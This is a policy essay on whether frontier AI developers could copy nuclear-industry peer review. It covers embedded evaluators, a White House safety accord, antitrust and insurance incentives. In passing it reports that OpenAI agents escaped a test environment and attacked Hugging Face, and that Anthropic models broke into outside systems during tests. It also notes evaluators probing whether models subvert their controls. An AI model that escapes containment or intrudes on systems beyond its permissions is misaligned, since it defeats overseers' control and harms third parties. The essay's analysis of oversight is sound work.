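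There is no public case of the Forum examining a member. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators to investigate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the proposal's three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on development, and eventually governments of every kind would coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed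 to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and a bank cannot choose its supervisors.

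Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

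Anthropic gave its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. These terms came out of some bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outsiders could publish.

On 5 November METR published the results of a review of Anthropic that had begun before the September pledge. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI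 research. If a WANO team disagreed with an operator in this way, the public would not normally find out.

However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

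His argument is hard to dismiss, though it suits the company. Nuclear operators show their weaknesses to each other and hide them from the public, whereas Anthropic let the public read METR's conclusions but hid much of the evidence from its rivals.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. Apollo Research has six people working there for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

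Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

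The rule about conversations could do a lot of damage, because engineers who know that the company will hear about a conversation are likely to say less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators, but he also pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI had linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge.

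### The White House accord and proposals for auditors

Six companies signed that accord with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the one-page document, each company promises to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), adds that the signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards".

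The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the idea that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. That would give the accord some force, but it would also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

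The signatories met US officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire an outside auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The board committee may be the most useful part. Peach Bottom's directors heard from INPO only after the plant had been shut. Under the accord, an auditor's bad report should routinely reach directors, though this will help only if they are independent and read it.

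The main argument for outside auditors is that the public cannot judge a company's safety claims for itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so the company gives it to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. The Cato Institute adds that an auditor's record would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident.

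The institute also approves of letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence. This seems the weakest part of the scheme, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, it conceded that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

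Google called for audits overseen by the government in June, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026). California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits.

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong, so FINRA can put a broker out of that business by expelling it, a power WANO has never had.

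An AI version would need an act of Congress to make membership compulsory. The accord instead left each company to hire its own auditor. Amodei was still setting out what AI legislation should contain in a second essay, which Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #197* in early December.

### Competition law

American competition law makes joint action riskier for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements solely to limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into that group.

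Arguing that an agreement improves safety might not help companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The lawyers think a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently, provided that each company set its own timetable. Admitting evaluators carries even less legal risk, because a company can do it without a rival's agreement.

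Plaintiffs have sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and Crowell & Moring think the accord's regular meetings may raise the same concern. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection. One of the two positions it offered was that existing law could recognise genuine, narrowly drawn cooperation.

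A WANO-style review limits nobody's output, so it should be easier to defend than a slowdown. But it would still let a rival's engineers see unreleased models and plans, and competitors who know each other's plans can coordinate without a formal agreement. American utilities hardly competed, so they lost little by letting each other into their plants. The Frontier Model Forum's members worked with their own lawyers for about a year to define what they could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

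### AI developers and WANO compared

| | Nuclear operators | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | WANO's, common to all members | Each company's own, due by the end of January |
| Inspectors | Staff of other operators | Non-profits and a consultancy that the company chooses |
| Scores | After every review, to the operator's chief executive | None |
| Insurer | American operators' mutual insurer required INPO's reports | No known equivalent |
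| Regulator | Usually a national one that can close a plant | No dedicated American one; some informal government control over releases |
| Countries | Nearly all with commercial reactors, including Russia and China | Forum and accord: American companies |

WANO's reviewers run plants themselves, but few people outside the leading AI developers have trained a frontier model. People who understand these companies well enough to criticise them often end up working there, a trend that the publication Transformer compared to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Outside evaluators are probably more independent than WANO's reviewers but less experienced, and what they learn at one company does not automatically lead to improvements at another.

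Developers could set up a mutual insurer, as American nuclear utilities did with NEIL. It could demand the evaluators' full reports, as NEIL demanded INPO's. But a handful of companies is a small group to share a very large loss, and a developer short of money might prefer to go uninsured.

Government pressure on the developers has been irregular. In June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and officials approved the first customers one by one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House discussed rules for frontier models with the leading companies and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. California has sued OpenAI, and the FTC is investigating several companies. In July, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported on a bill called the Frontier Act, which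 would let the federal government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A company therefore has reason to fear the government, as American utilities feared the NRC. But the government lacks a permanent inspectorate that has published rules and could act on an evaluator's warning.

No Chinese developer appears among the Forum's known members or the accord's signatories. China has its own industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed its safety commitments. These include testing models for dangers and being open about the models' limits, and are closer to a pledge than to a system of inspection. Contact between Chinese and American developers is possible, since Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed a set of safety commitments alongside American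 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The Soviet ministry was a less awkward partner in 1989 than Chinese developers are now, because it was not a competitor. Chinese models compete with American ones, and senior American officials have described the copying of American models as stealing. Transformer also argues that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. If that is right, American developers have the same reason to want a look inside Chinese companies as Western operators had to want one inside Soviet plants. But the Forum's members are using their joint body to keep Chinese companies out of their own models. Amodei's third step includes undemocratic governments, but Holland & Knight call it the most distant and speculative of the three.

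## Whether frontier AI developers have a comparable stake

WANO's founders expected an accident at any plant to cost them money, and this kept them together when they agreed on little else. AI developers have started to allow outside review, but they will keep funding joint safety work only if they have a similar reason. Their incentive largely depends on whether an accident at one developer would hurt its rivals or send them customers.

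### The case that one accident would hurt every developer

Trout thinks a disaster at one AI developer would hurt them all. He worries less about everyday faults because customers can see them. Benchmarks show how often each model invents facts, and reviewers write about bad computer code. Disasters are too rare to provide such a record, so after one, customers and voters would judge developers mostly by the reputation of AI in general. Trout cites a 2025 survey as a sign that the American public was already pessimistic. In the extreme case, he thinks, the industry could collapse and consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

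He expects developers to free ride, because one that cuts corners can get ahead while its competitors bear most of the cost of an accident. He also describes a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, which would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Suppose that five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A joint body through which developers shared test results would lower that figure, since a developer that knows four others have held back a similar model has a reason to reconsider.

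After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other utilities pressed them to settle, and they did. Trout uses the case to show how quickly the utilities realised that they shared a reputation. It also shows that companies can protect a shared reputation by keeping damaging information from the public.

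He finds only a possible "germ" of INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, which he thinks has a very long way to go. Antitrust law and mistrust between competitors hinder it, so he wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together and that would also inspect them. He doubts that sharing the cost of an accident would be enough. Congress required American nuclear operators to do that in 1975, and the Three Mile Island accident happened four years later.

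Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the subject. The company did not pay for his research, though, and his conclusions don't simply favour it. He thinks the case for government intervention is weak for small and medium-sized accidents, which companies like his employer already cover.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The warning supports Trout's view that a suitable insurer will not appear unless governments intervene. Damages that large would also make his remedy harder to carry out, because a mutual owned by a few developers would have to cover them.

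*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary bodies can do useful work on AI safety by drawing on developers' expertise, and it makes recommendations to industry bodies and national regulators. Aviation is the more encouraging precedent, because airlines compete for passengers and still cooperate on safety. But the success of a body that companies already support doesn't explain why AI developers would support one.

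### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public plainly states the shared stake. Even if its own models did no harm, the company wrote, a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic also warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Both worries resemble those of utility executives in 1979. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of such risks in the 335-page filing.

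Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Not every developer has made the same point. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, published its own prospectus earlier in 2026. According to Gizmodo, the prospectus discussed the damage Grok might do to the company's reputation but did not focus on public feeling about AI in general.

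Some developers also have a stake in one another through contracts. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX's AI arm under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. SpaceX and Microsoft are also large customers of Anthropic. If an accident ruined Anthropic, SpaceX would immediately lose a lot of money, whatever the public thought of Grok.

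Nuclear operators had few such financial ties. A utility in Nebraska would not have lost income if one in Ukraine had gone bankrupt. But a computing contract gives the supplier a reason to care about its own customer's safety, and little reason to care about safety at developers that buy their computing elsewhere.

### Ten developers and one precaution

American utilities mostly had their own territories, but AI developers compete for the same customers. Rerunning the ten-operator example with ten developers, again with invented numbers, shows what this changes.

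The chance of an accident stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, and its cost to the firm that has it at $5 billion. Each of the nine rivals still loses $2 billion, but now also gains $1.5 billion from new customers, for a net loss of $0.5 billion. Each developer therefore faces an expected loss of $5 million a year from its own accidents and $4.5 million from everyone else's. Other firms' accidents make up just under half of that total, compared with more than three-quarters for a nuclear operator.

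The precaution still halves one firm's risk and costs 6 million a year. It saves the developer that takes it 2.5 million and each of the nine rivals 0.25 million, so the industry spends 6 million to save 4.75 million. If all ten took it, each would be 1.25 million a year worse off, so they would not agree to the kind of penalty that the nuclear operators needed to make them act in their joint interest.

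The precaution is no longer in the rivals' joint self-interest once new customers make up for about three-fifths of what each rival loses, or roughly 1.2 billion out of 2 billion. A severe enough accident might leave rivals with losses well above the level that justifies the precaution, since new customers cannot make up for rules that shut down most of the market. Similarly, rival airlines' shares rise after small crashes and fall after large ones.

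The result also depends on where the rivals' new customers come from. The nine rivals gain 13.5 billion between them, but the developer that had the accident loses only 5 billion. Both figures can be right if the accident creates new business, for example from companies that buy AI to defend themselves against AI. If the rivals instead take over the careless developer's customers, its loss must include the 13.5 billion and rises to 18.5 billion. The precaution is then worth 9.25 million a year to that developer alone, so it will pay the 6 million without pressure from the others.

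The table shows what the precaution saves each year, in millions, against its cost of 6 million.

| | The firm that takes it | Each of the other nine | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | 2.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Developers, if an accident brings rivals new business | 2.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Developers, if rivals take the careless firm's customers | 9.25 | 0.25 | 11.5 |

A body like WANO would be less useful in either of the developers' cases. Where rivals win new business, the developers would not want such a strict standard. Where customers leave a careless firm, the firm has its own reason to be careful, provided that they would in fact leave and that it has enough assets to bear the whole loss. People harmed outside the industry are no better off in any of the three rows, so a government has as much reason as before to require the precaution.

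### Which risks competition makes worse

Competition discourages only some kinds of safety work. Trout points out that a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so he assumes that all developers spend heavily on the problem. Precautions against rare catastrophes bring no such reward. As signs that developers neglect these precautions, he cites news reports that they had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and some developers have since given outside evaluators access.

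A start-up also has to worry about surviving until the next round of funding. According to Trout, its managers most fear falling behind, which is likelier and more immediate than a huge lawsuit. He had expected the main problem to be that developers took too little care because they could not pay for the harm they might do, but he changed his mind. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is only his intuition, but it's reasonable, because a founder who thinks the winner will decide humanity's future will not be much deterred by a fine.

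Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going despite believing their technology could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was speaking for himself. Anthropic's spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry found a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace its releases together.

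Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean the company will slow down only if everyone does. A firm in the ten operators' position would say the same about the precaution. A firm that merely wanted to look responsible might say it too, because it gives up nothing by offering to stop if all its rivals stop first. RAND, an American research institute, also thinks competitive pressure raises doubts about whether developers can be left to regulate their own security.

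### Reactors last for decades

A utility that finished a reactor in 1986 expected to run it well into the twenty-first century, so it had to care what the public would think of nuclear power twenty years later. An AI developer's lead over its rivals lasts much less time than a reactor. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to build the most capable models, and that a training run can take weeks or months and still fail. If managers expect a rival to overtake them within months, they will probably care little about the industry's reputation in ten years.

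But the developers are also spending money on things that last longer than a model. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Most of its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so a general loss of confidence in AI could leave it unable to pay its bills.

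Anthropic's position is therefore a little like that of the American utilities with half-built reactors, which lost the most after Chernobyl. This is the best answer to the claim that AI developers have too little at stake in the long run. But a company with such bills also needs its revenue to keep growing, and a delay for safety testing costs it more than it would cost a company with few commitments.

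### Governments in a race

After Chernobyl, Italy could close its reactors and burn oil instead. A government that sees AI as a race has no easy substitute for its own developers, because it fears that stopping them would give another country the lead. An accident at one AI developer should therefore lead to regulation of the others less readily than accidents did in nuclear power.

Trout goes further. He thinks a government might rescue developers after a disaster if it considered them vital to the economy or national security, and that this is becoming more likely. Developers that expect a rescue have less to fear from their own accidents and from one another's.

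Governments can also punish one developer and spare the rest. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations, and the Commerce Department did not lift export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models until the end of June. Anthropic now warns investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and trouble with government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico. A developer that fears punishment for its opinions has less reason to see an accident at another company as the main threat, and a rival in favour with the government may benefit from the dispute.

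### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic and policy works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of that history concerns bombs, arms races and treaties, and only one of the four groups into which Hatz sorts the works deals with how countries regulate safety within their own borders. Critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, that experts disagree about the dangers, and that the technology is changing fast and unpredictably.

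Some of these objections matter less for power stations than for bombs, because private companies ran many reactors and electricity, like AI, has uses throughout the economy. The difference in the speed of change matters more. WANO's reviewers could compare a plant with written criteria because good practice in a control room changed slowly. WANO's performance indicators worked because a breakdown meant much the same thing in Spain as in Japan.

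Nothing like that exists for AI yet. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three specialists at Washington research institutes, write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science for testing frontier models. Models outgrow the benchmarks, and a certificate soon goes out of date because the system keeps changing. They recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring it continuously. WANO's reviewers already did roughly this when they judged how a plant was run rather than its design.

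The specialists also point out that inspecting a frontier model may produce information that is itself a national security asset. A foreign army would have had no use for a peer reviewer's finding that a Spanish plant kept poor maintenance records. But if an evaluator finds that a model can design a new kind of cyberattack, sharing that finding with rivals, especially Chinese ones, might spread the danger. Hatz describes a study by Ding that found the same difficulty in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the safety technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each had to reveal sensitive information about its own technology.

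Open-weight models raise a further problem because anyone can download and run them. A nuclear plant has one operator that reviewers can visit, but thousands of people may run the same open model on their own machines, sometimes with its safeguards removed. A review of the company that released the model would therefore miss most of what could go wrong.

Hatz answers critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. That seems right for WANO. The differences explain which of its practices AI developers could copy, such as visits and confidential reports, and why they may not share the motive behind it.

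### What rivals' sales show

Events in the summer of 2026 give a first test of whether AI developers have a comparable stake. On 21 July OpenAI said its own unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face, which had reported the attack the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

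An event study like those of American utilities after Chernobyl would be the natural way to look for contagion, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. Although Google, Microsoft and Meta did, AI models are only one of several things that affect their share prices, so revenue is the next best evidence.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, the quarter of the incidents, according to Financial Express. Customers did not desert it, but growth slowed to 47 per cent, and the increase was smaller in dollars too. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion in the first, a figure implied by the $16.3 billion Anthropic reported for the first half of the year.

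The incidents might have caused some of this slowdown, but there are better explanations. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, while OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right, customers were choosing between products, as they would have without the break-ins.

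OpenAI had the worst accident of the summer, yet it appears to have gained customers afterwards. Axios reported at the end of September that its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a whole year, was close to $70 billion, compared with more than $40 billion in reports from mid-August. The later figure comes from unnamed sources, and the jump may partly reflect a different way of counting, but even a much smaller rise would point to the same conclusion.

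This counts against the theory of contagion, and equally against the idea that customers will discipline a careless developer. In the rerun example, a developer that expected to lose its customers had ample reason to take the precaution. But OpenAI's customers seem to have stayed, so managers who watched that summer may have concluded that they could have an accident of this size without losing sales.

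There was one small sign of a competitive effect. Expansión's *China domina los modelos abiertos de IA y alcanzará a EU* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had used a version of a Chinese open model to contain the attack. He used the case to argue that Chinese open models had narrowed the gap with American ones. If an American accident makes Chinese models more attractive, American developers may have a common interest, though more in keeping customers from switching to Chinese models than in preventing accidents. Delangue defends open models and runs a company that hosts them, so he had his own reasons to tell the story. He called the attack an engineering error.

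ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* warned business customers about AI in general, treating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as one story and asking how companies should rethink their use of the technology. Anthropic tried to distinguish its incident from OpenAI's. It said that its models had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, not by breaking out of a sealed environment, and that the newest of them had stopped when it identified the systems as real. A company that expects outsiders to group it with its rivals has good reason to stress such differences, but doing so is hardly evidence of lost sales.

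Investors do not seem to have lost confidence either. In October, three months after the attack, press reports put Anthropic's likely stock market value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI companies' value depends on the continued spread of AI, which investors evidently still expected.

### What happened to rivals' freedom to operate

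Companies expected more trouble from the government than from their customers. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, many of them signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic was notably absent. The following Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open tools for defence against cyberattacks.

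Other companies feared a ban on open models, even though OpenAI's models were not open. They had some reason to, because many people thought open models were only three to six months behind the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Models that anyone could download might therefore do by the end of the year what OpenAI's models did in July. The letter is the clearest sign from that summer of a shared stake, because companies that had nothing to do with the attack worked to limit its consequences for themselves.

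Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded an inspectorate. The AI companies' first joint steps, however, were to lobby against a rule and to build defensive products that some of them could presumably sell. Their interests also differed. A ban on open models would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, and Meta, which has released open models, more than it would hurt Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. Anthropic may have had other reasons for not signing.

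It's harder to say how much new regulation the attack produced, because much was already on its way. The White House was holding back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Hassabis published his proposal for an AI version of FINRA. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues write that Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The FTC's inquiry into the developers also reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure.

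The September accord and the Californian laws on auditors followed the attack, which probably contributed to them. In the accord, OpenAI's competitors made the same promises as OpenAI, and they have to pay to keep them whatever their own record. This is a mild form of contagion through regulation, since nobody can enforce the accord. No government appears to have withdrawn a rival's model from sale because of what OpenAI's agents did. By contrast, Germany took its oldest reactors off the grid within days of Fukushima, although their operators had done nothing wrong.

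Public hostility towards AI could still lead to stricter rules. Politicians of both American parties campaign against AI, and there have been protests against AI and data centres, several reportedly involving gunshots, according to Gizmodo. People object to the land, water and electricity that data centres use, and Anthropic told investors that their opponents were becoming better organised. This anger falls on the whole industry, as Trout's argument predicts, but much of it has nothing to do with accidents, so a developer whose tests were flawless could still lose the permit for a data centre.

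The July attack is a limited test because it damaged a company's systems but forced no one to evacuate. Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, but the utilities paid for it over the following decade. Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, American lawmakers are still deciding what to require of AI developers, and a second accident before they decide could cost OpenAI's rivals far more than the first.
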